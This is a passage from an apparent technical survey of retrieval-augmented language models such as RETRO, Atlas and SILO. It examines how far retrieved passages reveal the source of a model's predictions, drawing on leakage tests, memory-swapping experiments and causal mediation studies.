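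CA(h, Y) = Σⱼ aⱼ · V yⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(s)

The vectors y₁, y₂, … are the encoded tokens of the neighbours (256 tokens for two neighbours). The score sⱼ is a learned measure of how well yⱼ matches h, and V is a learned matrix. The network adds the result to h and passes the sum to the next layer.

RETRO's memory held 600 billion tokens during training and 1.75 trillion in the main tests, and a search took about 10 milliseconds. RETRO retrieves from its training corpus in the sense that the memory and the training text come from the same collection. But the network trained on about 419 billion tokens, so it had learned to predict at most a quarter of what the larger memory contained. Passages outside that quarter could affect its output mainly through retrieval, which helps with auditing. To identify those passages, an auditor would need a record of the training run as well as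 a copy of the memory.

### Which influences a reader can list

For a token xᵢ in chunk number u, RETRO computes

p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, Ret(C₁), …, Ret(C_{u−1}); θ)

where Ret(C) stands for the neighbours retrieved for chunk C. The cross-attention layers for chunk u read only the neighbours of the preceding chunk, Ret(C_{u−1}). The earlier neighbours are in the formula because they have already altered the vectors of earlier tokens. Self-attention, the ordinary mechanism by which each token takes in information from the tokens before it, carries that information forward.

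RETRO processes up to 2,048 tokens at a time, which makes 32 chunks. With two neighbours per chunk, a token in the last chunk attends directly to two passages but may depend on 62 of them, or about 7,900 tokens of text. A program can list all 62, and a person could read them in half an hour. Retrieving more neighbours improves predictions slightly. On web text, the largest model did best with 30 to 40 per chunk, but this was only about 3% better than with two. A developer who cared about inspection could keep two neighbours per chunk and get only slightly worse predictions.

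The list of retrieved passages is complete, but it doesn't show how much each passage contributed. In kNN-LM, anyone with the record can calculate this. In RETRO, the numbers aⱼ show how heavily one layer weighted each retrieved token, but the layers above then transform the result, so nobody can read a passage's contribution to the prediction from these numbers.

As in kNN-LM, training data also affects predictions through the weights and the embeddings, and the retrieved passages don't show these effects. RETRO's embeddings come from BERT, so BERT's training data affects predictions too.

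### The beaver and Hamlet samples

The RETRO paper's evidence for transparency is a set of tables that print generated text beside the passages retrieved for it. The colour of each generated token shows how many tokens in a row, ending with that one, also appear in the neighbours of the preceding chunk, from zero to five or more.

Given the prompt "Beavers are interesting animals that live near rivers. They build", RETRO without retrieval finished the sentence and then moved on to frogs, golden retrievers, kangaroos, meerkats and penguins. With retrieval, it kept writing about beavers, and the chunks it retrieved were also about beavers. Borgeaud and colleagues write that the retrieved chunks "influence the sample as there are overlaps" between the chunks and the generated text.

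The difference between the two samples is fair evidence of influence, although there is only one sample of each kind and sampling is partly random. The overlap with the neighbours is weaker evidence, because two texts about beavers will share some phrases whether or not one influenced the other. The sample written without retrieval begins "dams to create ponds", and one of the neighbours, which that run never received, also contains "to create ponds". The program would have coloured those three words if it had compared that sample with the neighbours.

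Generated text can also share a phrase with its neighbours and still be false. In the sample written with retrieval, beavers use their teeth "to gnaw at rocks". In the neighbours for that chunk, beavers pick up rocks and sticks for their dams and gnaw at trees. The passages contain all the words of the false claim, but neither supports it. Displaying them is useful here because a reader who checks them can see that the statement is wrong and guess how it came about.

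The next sentence says that beavers steer with their flat tails. Neither neighbour for that chunk mentions steering, but a passage retrieved one step earlier, for the prompt, compares a beaver's tail to a rudder. The idea may have come from that passage through self-attention, or from the weights. The colours don't show which, because they mark only identical tokens in the most recent neighbours, and so miss influence that comes from an earlier passage or leads to different words.

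The Hamlet sample is a much clearer case of copying. Given the opening lines of the play without retrieval, RETRO invented plausible dialogue and then had Francisco repeat "Approach me not" over and over. With retrieval, it continued with Shakespeare's text for three chunks. That match is too long to be a coincidence, and the sample without retrieval suggests that the network could not have produced the scene from its weights alone.

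At one point a reader can tell which neighbour the network followed. The search had returned two copies of the scene from *Hamlet*, but one broke off and was followed by the prologue to *Romeo and Juliet*. The generated text continued with *Hamlet*, as the other copy did. A few lines later it has "Bernardo hath my place", which matches one retrieved edition but not the other, where the verb is "has".

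The paper prints two more samples like this, in which RETRO continues the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and the digits of pi from the hundredth decimal place. For pi, it gave two more correct digits without retrieval, and with retrieval it copied a long series of them from the retrieved passages. Since nobody can guess the digits of pi from context, this is good evidence that the output depended on those passages. But three of the four samples use texts that exist on the web in many identical copies. They show how RETRO behaves when the memory contains the right continuation word for word, which isn't the case for most of what people ask a language model to write.

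### Measuring influence directly

In a better test, reported in the appendix, Borgeaud and colleagues calculated how much retrieval raised the probability of each token in existing articles. This measures the combined influence of all the neighbours, whether or not they share any words with the article.

One of the articles is about *Great Circle*, a 2021 novel by Maggie Shipstead. Retrieval made the name "Publishers Weekly" much easier to predict where the article quotes a review. The neighbours were about other books the magazine had reviewed. In an article about the 2021 final of Ireland's Gaelic football championship, retrieval made it easier to predict that Tyrone was one of the teams, and the neighbour that named Tyrone was about the 2018 final.

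These passages influenced the prediction without supporting it. Tyrone's appearance in the 2018 final is not evidence that it played in the 2021 final. The name happened to be correct, but the same neighbour would presumably have made "Tyrone" more probable in an article about a year when other teams played. A reader who saw the neighbour beside the finished sentence would have good reason to distrust the sentence, but someone who saw only a highlighted match on "Tyrone" might take it for confirmation.

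A third article, about the Tokyo Paralympics, shows both influence and support. It gives the originally scheduled dates of the games, which also appear in the neighbours.

### With retrieval switched off

RETRO can run without its memory if the program skips the cross-attention layers. Borgeaud and colleagues compared this version with an ordinary language model of about the same size. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits that a model's predictions would need to encode each byte of the test text. As with perplexity, lower is better. These are the results for the largest models:

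| Test text | Ordinary model | RETRO, retrieval off | RETRO, retrieval on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (C4) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Wikipedia articles new or heavily edited in September 2021 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Summaries of articles (Curation Corpus) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The paper presents the middle columns as an advantage, since one model can serve both purposes, but they also weaken the hope of finding a model's knowledge in its memory. Borgeaud and colleagues wanted to separate memorisation from the network's other abilities. If training had moved knowledge out of the weights and into the memory, RETRO should have done worse than an ordinary model once the memory was removed. It did just as well, so its weights seem to hold about as much knowledge as an ordinary model's. These scores are averages over all kinds of text and might not show a loss of rare facts. Still, they give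 no sign that the memory replaced anything in the weights, so the retrieved passages are at best a partial account of where a prediction came from.

Developers can also add retrieval to a finished model by freezing its weights and training only the encoder and the cross-attention layers. Borgeaud and colleagues found that this took about 3% as much text as training from scratch and worked almost as well. An auditor might prefer a model built this way because switching off retrieval restores exactly the original model, so any difference between outputs with and without retrieval must come from the retrieved text and the added layers. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the model got worse at working without retrieval, apparently because it had come to rely more on the memory.

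How much RETRO depends on its neighbours varies with the size of the memory and the kind of text. When the memory held only the four billion tokens of Wikipedia, the largest model scored 0.78 bits per byte on web pages (lower is better), the same as with no retrieval. With 36 billion tokens, it scored 0.77. The full memory cut the score on computer code from GitHub by more than half, from 0.420 to 0.199, but barely changed it on mathematics exercises, from 1.177 to 1.164. In all these cases, the program could have shown the user the same number of neighbours in the same format.

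Dependence was also a concern when Borgeaud and colleagues trained RETRO to answer questions from the Natural Questions dataset, giving it 20 Wikipedia passages with each question. RETRO gave the exact answer 45.5% of the time, compared with 30.4% for an ordinary model without passages and 51.4% for FiD, an earlier system that also reads retrieved passages. The researchers suspected that FiD did better because its underlying network relies more on its encoder, the part that processes the passages. They suggested that future work look for "ways of forcing Retro to rely further on the retrieval encoder output".

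### Where the gains come from

Leakage could explain RETRO's gains, as it explained much of kNN-LM's improvement on Wikipedia. Borgeaud and colleagues deleted training documents that closely resembled test documents, but some overlap remained. They therefore measured leakage chunk by chunk. For each 64-token test chunk, they searched the training data for the ten nearest neighbours and found s, the length of the longest run of tokens that the chunk shared with any of them. They then calculated the score using only chunks with limited overlap:

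bits per byte at limit α = (total bits for chunks with s/64 ≤ α) / (total bytes in those chunks)

A limit of α = 1 includes every chunk, and lower limits exclude more of the copied text. RETRO benefited more from leakage than the ordinary model did, but it was still ahead at α = 12.5%, where the remaining chunks shared fewer than eight tokens in a row with their nearest neighbours. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that leakage explained only "a modest fraction" of the gains, and that RETRO could also generalise from what it retrieved.

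Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, examined single tokens instead of chunks. DeepMind had not released RETRO, so the team rebuilt one of its smaller versions, with 425 million parameters, and trained it on a public collection of 52 billion tokens. For each token in the validation text, they measured the longest run of tokens ending there that also appeared in the neighbours, which is essentially the count DeepMind used to colour its tables. They then compared the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct token a lower probability, with retrieval on and off.

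Retrieval reduced the total loss by 11%. It made predictions slightly worse on balance for tokens that did not appear in the neighbours, so the whole net gain came from tokens that did. With retrieval on, the fifth token in a run of tokens shared with the neighbours had only 6% of the average loss of a token with no overlap. Part of this gap would exist without retrieval, since the last words of a common phrase are easy to predict. Norlund and colleagues concluded that the gains come "almost exclusively" from copying.

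Both sets of measurements can be correct, because a chunk that shares no run of eight tokens with its neighbours can still share dozens of shorter runs, including the names and dates that are hardest to predict. The DeepMind filter removes long quotations but leaves these shorter matches in. The improvement on chunks below the limit is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than it first appears.

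"Copying" describes the Hamlet sample well, but it is too strong for overlaps of one or two tokens. The neighbours in the football example contained several team names and many other words, so making "Tyrone" more probable at the right point in the sentence was more selective than repeating the next word of a passage. The count of overlapping tokens can't distinguish this from cruder repetition. The result for tokens without overlap is stronger evidence against RETRO having learned something general from its neighbours, because that should have made it better at predicting words they don't contain, and on average it did not improve on those words.

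Retrieval made some of the tokens without overlap more probable and others less probable, which that average does not show. The passages therefore influenced predictions even where a display of shared words would show nothing.

The gains also varied by type of text. Retrieval reduced the loss by 42% on GitHub code, which is full of repeated boilerplate, but by only 3% on Wikipedia. It made the least difference on encyclopedia articles, whose sources readers would most like to check.

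These figures call for caution because the rebuilt model was small and its memory was about 2.5% of the size of DeepMind's. During testing, the search covered the training set and all validation documents except the one being predicted, which probably increased the overlap. Norlund and colleagues also didn't train a separate ordinary model for comparison, although DeepMind's results suggest that RETRO without retrieval is a good substitute. They expect larger models to improve mostly on tokens without overlap, with or without retrieval, which would leave their conclusion intact, but they did not test this.

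### Searching for shared words

If the gains come from shared words, a search for shared words should help more than a search for similar meaning. Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023), in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, tested this with a similar model trained on the same collection. They first found that the benefit from retrieval had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the number of tokens a neighbour shared with the text, and 0.33 with the neighbour's closeness to the text in embedding space.

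Without retraining the model, they then replaced the embedding search with BM25, a standard keyword formula that scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. Perplexity was 14.00 with retrieval off, 10.87 with the embedding search and 8.95 with BM25, so changing only the search lowered perplexity by another 18%.

The embedding search misses most of the passages with the highest overlap. Only 22% of the top four BM25 results appeared among the thousand nearest neighbours by embedding. This bears on DeepMind's leakage test too, since that test looked for copied text only among the ten nearest neighbours by embedding. Some chunks that it classified as new may have had closer matches elsewhere in the corpus. (Doostmohammadi and colleagues used a different embedding network from DeepMind's, so the size of the effect may differ.)

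Keyword search is more transparent, though Doostmohammadi and colleagues do not discuss this advantage. A BM25 score is a sum over shared words, so anyone can check it. If a RETRO model used BM25, people could fully explain its search step, and at least on this test it would also predict better. The experiment measured only the prediction of existing text, so free writing and question answering may not improve in the same way.

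A model that mostly copies is easier to trace. If the output repeats twenty words from a neighbour, a person can find the source by eye without understanding how the network works, and deleting the passage will probably change the output. But this supports a narrower claim than DeepMind's, because it covers only text that repeats a source. It leaves out text where RETRO combines, rephrases or draws conclusions, which is where people most need an explanation. For long copied passages, retrieval isn't essential to finding the source, because an ordinary text search of the corpus would also find it.

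### NVIDIA's reproduction

The largest independent test of RETRO came from a team led by NVIDIA researchers. In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) trained RETRO models with up to 9.5 billion parameters and a memory of 330 billion tokens, and compared them with ordinary models trained on the same text. Retrieval again improved prediction, lowering perplexity from 7.86 to 6.72 at the largest size. However, average accuracy on nine standard tests of language understanding rose by less than one percentage point.

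Their version of RETRO scored 40.9% on Natural Questions. When they moved the most relevant passage out of the encoder and put it directly in front of the question, the score rose to 54.1%. Since the model had access to the passage both times, this fits DeepMind's suspicion that RETRO makes too little use of text that comes through its encoder.

Changing the contents of RETRO's memory affected its output in the expected direction, which is a point in favour of editing the memory, but the effect was small. A 1.5-billion-parameter model produced toxic text for 40% of test prompts when it searched its training corpus, compared with 37% for the ordinary model without retrieval. With a memory of Wikipedia text instead, the figure fell to 35%. Most of the toxic output was evidently due to the prompts and the weights. Filtering was less successful than swapping the memory, and it made hardly any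 difference when the program fetched up to ten neighbours and kept the two least toxic.

In a follow-up, *InstructRetro* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023), NVIDIA researchers continued training an ordinary 43-billion-parameter model with retrieval from 1.2 trillion tokens. The resulting 48-billion-parameter model was the largest yet trained with retrieval in this way. The researchers then trained it to follow instructions, with the neighbour encoder switched off. In the tests, they put the retrieved passages in the prompt and compared results with the encoder on and off. On Natural Questions, the model scored 38.6% with the encoder and 38.9% without it, and the other tests gave similar results.

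Even without its encoder, the model did about 7% better on short-answer questions than a counterpart trained on the same text without retrieval. NVIDIA's explanation is that training with retrieval had made the network better at using information in its context. The passages going through the encoder, however, no longer made a measurable difference, so someone inspecting them would have been reading text that the system had retrieved and processed but that had almost no bearing on the answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the instruction training left out the encoder, which NVIDIA suggests including in future work.

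### RETRO-style training in 2025 and 2026

Few developers seem to have followed this path, and no larger RETRO-style model appears to have come after NVIDIA's. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) observes that most research on memory for language models adds it when the model runs, and that few methods build it into pretraining. Its own method uses memory in pretraining but then condenses what the memory contributed into a separate neural module. The finished system doesn't search, so there are no retrieved passages to inspect. *Memory Grafting* (2026) also avoids searching for documents, because searching and reading longer inputs slow a model down every time it runs. It instead uses a memory table that developers compute once in advance. For auditing, both methods return to storing knowledge in a form that people can't read.

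Parts of RETRO's design are still in use. Like RETRO, *Retrieval from Within* (2026) has a model read pre-encoded chunks through cross-attention, but it adds this ability to an existing model by training about 164,000 new parameters. *Efficient and Effective Internal Memory Retrieval for LLM-Based Healthcare Prediction* (2026) adapts chunked cross-attention to refine retrieved vectors for medical predictions. NVIDIA's *RETRO Model* page, in the documentation for its NeMo 2.0 toolkit, describes the original architecture for developers who want to train a RETRO model.

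Most current systems put the retrieved passages in the prompt, and searching the training corpus can be useful there too. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* compared memories built from a model's own training data with memories built from text the model had never seen. For its larger models, which had up to three billion parameters, the training data gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of unseen text. As with kNN-LM, the memory helps even when the network has already trained on its contents.

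## Atlas: inspecting, filtering and swapping the retrieved passages

The RETRO team suspected that FiD answered questions better than RETRO because it made more use of the passages it read. Atlas (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) processes passages the way FiD does and adds a search network that trains together with the language model. The team wanted to find out whether a model needs a lot of knowledge in its weights to learn a task from a few examples. After training on 64 examples, their largest model, with 11 billion weights, correctly answered 42.4% of Natural Questions, compared with 39.6% for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights.

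Atlas's designers, like RETRO's, list interpretability as an advantage of an external memory, but they did more to find out what people can learn from one. They counted how many of the retrieved passages came from each source, read a sample of them, filtered out suspicious ones and replaced the whole memory.

### How Atlas searches and reads

The search network scores each stored passage d against the question q by the dot product of their embeddings,

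s(d, q) = E(d) · E(q)

which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. The highest-scoring passages go to T5, a Google language model that consists of an encoder and a decoder. Atlas puts the question in front of each passage, and the encoder turns each of these pairs into vectors separately. The decoder then attends to all the vectors together while it writes the answer. Since every pair also contains the question, the decoder could still ignore the passages and answer from its weights.

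RETRO's search embeddings stayed fixed, but Atlas's search network learns from the language model. During training, the program gives the model one passage at a time and records how probable the correct output a becomes. These probabilities, scaled to add up to 1, are the targets for the search network:

target for dₖ = p(a | dₖ, q) / Σᵢ p(a | dᵢ, q)

If the correct output has a probability of 0.6 with one passage and 0.2 with another, the targets are 0.75 and 0.25. The search network therefore learns to give high ranks to the kinds of passage that have helped the language model, but a high rank doesn't prove that a passage influenced a particular answer.

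Izacard and colleagues also tried leaving out one passage at a time and recording how probable the model still found the correct output. This leave-one-out comparison defines a retrieved passage's influence. It trained the search network about as well, but they chose the method that needed less computation.

The full memory holds 387 million passages. About 350 million come from a 2020 copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest come from a December 2021 copy of Wikipedia. Atlas trained on the same collection that it searches, and the program excluded the passage being predicted from the search results so that Atlas couldn't copy it. But this training lasted 10,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 1.3 million in total, which would cover at most 0.3% of the memory. Most of the knowledge in the weights came from T5's earlier training on an older collection of web text.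 The two collections surely share many pages and facts, so someone who finds a fact in a retrieved passage can't tell whether the weights hold it too.

### Reading the passages

Izacard and colleagues inspected the passages that Atlas retrieved for MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. With 30 passages per question and five training examples per subject, Atlas answered 56.4% correctly. A T5 model trained on the same text without retrieval scored 43.5%, and random guessing would score 25%.

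On average, 85% of the passages came from Common Crawl and 15% from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's share was 73% for abstract algebra and 3% for "moral scenarios". Anyone with a record of the passages can make such a count and could find, for instance, that a system answers medical questions from advertisements. But a source's share of the passages is a poor guide to its importance. When the researchers removed Common Crawl, the source of most passages, from the memory, the score fell only to 52.8%.

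They also read the passages retrieved for 50 questions that Atlas had answered correctly. For 13 questions (26%), a passage plainly stated all the necessary information. For 22 (44%), the passages contained partly useful background, such as the context of a quotation or a figure that narrowed down the options. One question (2%) appeared word for word in a passage, with its answer. For the remaining 14 (28%), they found nothing that obviously made the question easier.

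In those 14 cases the passages don't explain the answer to a human reader. The answer may have come from Atlas's weights or from a lucky guess, or the passages may have helped in some way that the researchers missed. If Atlas had answered about 42% of the questions reliably and picked at random on the rest, it would have scored 56.4%, and about a quarter of its correct answers would have been lucky guesses. This split is simplified, but it shows that guessing alone could produce a figure close to 28%. A reader who saw only the passages and the answer couldn't tell which explanation was right. They could see that the passages didn't support the answer, which is a useful warning that an ordinary language model doesn't provide.

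In the other 36 cases, the researchers judged that the passages would help a non-expert. This suggests that the passages support the answers, but it doesn't show that Atlas used them. T5's score without passages suggests that Atlas could have answered many of the same questions without them. The sample also left out wrong answers, so it can't show whether helpful passages were more common when Atlas was right. With only 50 questions, the true share of unhelpful passages could plausibly be anywhere between 17% and 42%.

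Across the whole test, the text of the correct option appeared in the top 25 passages for 30% of questions. Atlas was right 55% of the time when the text never appeared, and 77% when it appeared more than 15 times. The repeated mentions may have led Atlas to the answer. But a fact that appears on many web pages probably also appeared many times in T5's training text, so Atlas may have been able to answer these questions from its weights. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to delete the mentions and run Atlas again, or test T5 on the same questions without retrieval.

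The overall score also limits how much the mentions can explain. If 70% of questions have no mention and Atlas gets 55% of them right, it needs to get only about 60% of the rest right to reach 56.4% overall. So the 77% accuracy must apply to a small group of questions.

### Removing leaked exam questions

MMLU's questions come from real exams, and some of those exams are on the web. Izacard and colleagues looked for retrieved passages that repeated a run of words from the question at least 75% as long as the question itself. After checking these by hand, they estimated that 2.8% of the questions had leaked into the memory. When they removed every suspect passage from the search results and reran the language model, the score fell from 56.4% to 55.8%.

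A practical advantage of Atlas's external memory is that the researchers could remove the leaked passages and observe the effect. RETRO's designers had estimated the effect of leakage by leaving overlapping text out of the score. With an ordinary language model, the Atlas researchers would have had to find the leaked questions in its training text and train it again.

The drop is only about a fifth of the estimated share of leaked questions, so Atlas apparently did as well on most of them without the leaked passage. Someone who saw an exam question and its answer among the passages would therefore often have been wrong to assume that Atlas had copied the answer.

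The paper goes too far in presenting the filtered score as an estimate of "pure, non-leaked performance". T5 may have seen the same exam pages in its original training, and filtering the memory doesn't change the weights. The researchers point out that models trained on much larger collections have probably seen more leaked questions, which are hard to detect without retrieval.

Leakage through retrieval has become a bigger concern now that AI agents search the live web. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent that searches in many steps. On 544 of the longer medical questions from MMLU, the agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer in 42 cases, or about 8%. Because the agent records each step, the researchers could compare its provisional answer at the step when it found such a page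 with its answer one step later. Accuracy rose from 18%, counting a missing answer as wrong, to 82%.

Google's Gemini Deep Research gives outsiders only its answer, a summary and a list of the pages it visited. Wang and colleagues found both the question and the answer on a visited page for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam. But Gemini scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so the leaked pages can't have raised its score by much. A reader with only the list of pages would have had reason to think that Gemini owed most of its success to leaked answers.

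### Swapping the memory

The best evidence that Atlas depends on its memory comes from an experiment in which Izacard and colleagues replaced it. They collected questions whose answers had changed between 2017 and 2020. For example, the footballer Theo Walcott played for Arsenal in 2017 and for Everton in 2020. They trained Atlas on 248 such questions with the answers from one year, then tested it on 806 others with a copy of Wikipedia from either year:

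| Answers used in training | Date of the memory | Gave the 2017 answer | Gave the 2020 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 57.7% | 1.5% |
| 2017 | 2020 | 10.2% | 53.1% |
| 2020 | 2017 | 50.1% | 4.2% |
| 2020 | 2020 | 3.5% | 60.5% |

After training on 2017 answers, Atlas did almost as well on 2020 questions when its memory was replaced with one from 2020, without any change to its weights. The swap also worked in reverse, from 2020 to 2017. A T5 model without a memory answered only 12.1% of the 2017 questions correctly after training on that year's answers, and updating it would have required further training.

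Swapping the memory tests whether it affects the answers, because the question and the weights stay the same. If the answers change from those of 2017 to those of 2020, the swap must have caused the change. Inspecting passages can't show this, because a passage and an answer can agree whether or not one caused the other, as with the cookery book and the boiling point of water.

The researchers chose facts that change over time, and T5 knew few of them, so its weights held little that could conflict with the retrieved passages. The result is weaker evidence about well-known facts, such as the capital of Sweden. The swap also replaced all of Wikipedia at once, so it shows that Atlas depends on the memory as a whole, but not which passage an answer depends on.

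Even after all the passages are replaced, the model still gives some old answers. The 10.2% in the table may come partly from the weights, but the new passages can also contain old answers, since a 2020 article about Walcott would still mention Arsenal. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), the earlier paper by Lewis and colleagues that introduced the name RAG, found a similar result when it tested 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With a memory from the right year, the system named about 70% of the office holders correctly. With a 2018 memory it still named the 2016 leader 12% of the time, while with a 2016 memory it named the 2018 leader only 4% of the time. Encyclopedias also record previous office holders, which may explain the difference.

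Researchers can also change single facts in the retrieved passages. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, used value substitution on FiD, whose design Atlas shares. They took questions that FiD had answered correctly and replaced every occurrence of the answer in the retrieved passages with another answer of the same type. For example, a sentence saying that an American football team won its division in 1995 might now give the year as 1936. With 100 passages per question, FiD kept its original answer in 2.4% of cases, gave the substitute in 64.5%, and gave some other answer in the rest.

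FiD learned to rely on its passages rather than fall back on its weights because the passages usually contained the right answer during training. A set of 100 passages contained it almost 90% of the time, while a single passage contained it only about half the time. When Chen and colleagues trained FiD with a single passage per question, it kept the original answer in 10.1% of cases. An earlier test by Longpre and colleagues, *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), also used a single passage and found 17%.

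Chen and colleagues also found two problems for anyone who reads or edits the passages. Models often kept giving an answer with high confidence after the researchers had changed the passage to contradict it, for instance by stating that a team "did not win". Here the passage influences the answer without supporting it. When the passages disagreed, models tended to choose the answer that matched the knowledge in their weights. Since the correct answer appeared in about 17 of the 100 passages on average, an operator who edited only one would create this kind of disagreement.

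Tests that remove one passage at a time can understate how much a model depends on its retrieved passages, even when the passages hold different facts. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave Qwen-3 8B and GPT-5.2 questions that require two facts from different passages. Removing one supporting passage reduced accuracy, but removing both reduced it far more than removing either one alone.

An answer can even depend on a passage for one word and on the model's weights for the next. In an example from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway that included the title *The Sun Also Rises*. One passage mattered greatly for the word "Sun", but no passage mattered much more than the others for the words after it. Given "The Sun", the system's language model could complete the title without any passages. Because the displayed passage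 contains the whole title, a reader would probably assume that all four words came from it.

### What makes Atlas copy

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, examined when Atlas follows a passage and which parts of the network are involved. They set the search network aside and supplied the passages themselves. Here is how Atlas answered the question "What is the capital of Sweden?" after reading different sentences:

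| Answer | Probability | Sentence supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 0.84 | In 1634, Stockholm became the official capital of Sweden. |
| Milan | 0.95 | In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden. |
| Milan | 0.98 | Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634. |
| Stockholm | 0.67 | Milan became well-known since 1634. |
| Stockholm | 0.64 | In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Italy. |
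| Stockholm | 0.51 | Milan has been the capital since 1634. |

Atlas could produce the right answer, but it assigned the highest probability to "Milan" after a sentence that linked Milan to Sweden without mentioning a capital. The sentence strongly influenced the answer without supporting it, and few people who read it would have predicted "Milan".

To find where in the network this happens, Farahani and Johansson use causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through one part of a system. They run Atlas on a sentence that contains the true answer and on a copy that contains a false one, and save the network's internal vectors from the false copy. Then they run the true sentence again, but replace the vectors at one position and layer with the saved ones. If the output moves towards the false answer, those vectors carry some of the effect.

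They measure the output by

Y = log [ p(false answer) / p(true answer) ]

The total effect is the change in Y when the whole sentence changes. The indirect effect is the change in Y when only the chosen vectors change:

total effect = Y(false sentence) − Y(true sentence)

indirect effect = Y(true sentence with the saved vectors) − Y(true sentence)

Suppose that Atlas gives Stockholm 0.84 and Milan 0.01 after the true sentence, so that Y is −4.4. After the false sentence it gives Milan 0.95 and Stockholm 0.02, and Y is 3.9. The total effect is 8.3. If replacing the vectors for one word raises Milan to 0.30 and lowers Stockholm to 0.60, Y becomes −0.7. The indirect effect is then 3.7, or about 45% of the total. (Only the 0.84 and 0.95 are real results.)

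Farahani and Johansson did this for about 1,250 questions covering 27 kinds of fact, such as capitals, birthplaces and company headquarters. Atlas mostly answered according to the altered sentence. Almost all of the indirect effect passed through the vectors for the answer ("Milan" in the example) rather than those for the other words in the sentence.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested what makes Atlas treat a sentence as relevant. They kept the false answer in place and added random noise to the vectors for the subject ("Sweden") or for the words that express the relation ("the capital of"). They then restored parts of the network one at a time to see which ones brought the false answer back. The subject and the relation mattered about equally, and their effect was strongest in the early layers. In later layers, the vectors for the answer became more important. The researchers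 conclude that Atlas first evaluates whether the passage is relevant to the question and, if it is, copies the answer.

A reader can follow the copying stage because the answer is in the passage. The relevance judgement, however, happens inside the network and doesn't always match a person's, as the table shows. A reader can therefore see what Atlas could have copied from the passage, but may still be unable to predict whether it did.

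Farahani and Johansson tested Atlas only on questions it answered correctly both with and without a passage. This strengthens the evidence that Atlas depends on the passage, since it copied false answers even though its weights held the true ones. But the experiments don't show how the two stages work for facts missing from the weights. Most of the passages were also single sentences built from templates, such as "The capital of [subject] is [object]", whereas Atlas normally reads dozens of passages of varying quality. A check with real retrieved documents gave similar results, but it also used one document at a time, and only documents that mentioned the subject and the answer once each.

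In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) tried to directly control whether three newer models, each with one or two billion weights, copied an answer from the passage or recalled one. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal vectors for irrelevant and relevant passages, then added or subtracted this difference while the model ran. Making a model copy was fairly easy and worked at several positions in the input. Making it ignore a false passage and recall the true answer took a change about ten times as large, worked only at the position of the false answer, and made the model's output less fluent. The models had no search component. They were also instructed to copy an answer from the passage if it contained one, and Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the results.

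## Keeping facts out of the weights: SILO and limited memory language models

When the memory holds a model's own training data, the weights have also learned from those documents. A list of retrieved passages does not show what the weights learned, and deleting a passage does not remove it. This is the main obstacle to coverage in kNN-LM and RETRO, and Atlas has the same problem wherever its memory overlaps with T5's training text.

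Developers can avoid the problem by controlling what the weights learn. SILO keeps whole documents out of training and makes them available only through the memory. Limited memory language models train on every document, but in a way that makes the network less likely to memorise the facts.

### SILO and its removable memory

Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) built SILO for legal reasons. In *SILO Language Models*, they point out that developers train models on copyrighted books, news and private text, and have no practical way to remove a text from the weights if its owner objects. Training only on text that anyone may use avoids this problem but produces a worse model, because such text is largely code, court decisions and old books. Min and colleagues therefore trained SILO's weights on low-risk text and put the riskier text in an external memory.

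The main SILO model has 1.3 billion weights and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of public-domain text and permissively licensed software and discussions. Code made up 59% of the training data and legal text 27%. The data excluded Wikipedia because its licence requires users to give credit, and nobody has settled how a language model should do that.

They tried two ways of using the memory. One was the kNN-LM method, which blends the network's probabilities with those from the nearest stored tokens. The other was a keyword search that found the most similar block of text and pasted it in front of the input. For comparison they used Pythia, a model of about the same size whose training text included a large amount of copyrighted material. These are the average perplexities (lower is better) on eight kinds of text, seven of them largely absent from SILO's training:

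| System | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| SILO without a memory | 19.0 |
| SILO with pasted text | 16.9 |
| SILO with nearest-neighbour memory | 12.0 |
| Pythia without a memory | 11.3 |

On average, the nearest-neighbour memory closed about 90% of the gap to Pythia ((19.0 − 12.0) / (19.0 − 11.3)), while pasting text closed 27%. With the nearest-neighbour memory, SILO beat Pythia on news, emails and hospital notes, but closed only half the gap on Wikipedia and 28% on a large collection of books.

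The test also favoured SILO in two ways. Min and colleagues built a separate memory for each kind of text, so when SILO predicted emails from the Enron company, it searched only other Enron emails. Pythia ran without a memory, although they found that adding one improves Pythia too. Near copies in the memory may also explain some of the gains, since emails quote each other and hospital notes reuse stock phrases.

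The researchers replaced parts of SILO with Pythia's to find out what limited SILO's performance. Predictions improved a lot when Pythia supplied the ordinary probabilities, but only slightly when it supplied the vectors for the search. SILO's network, trained mostly on code and law, could therefore still find useful neighbours in novels and emails.

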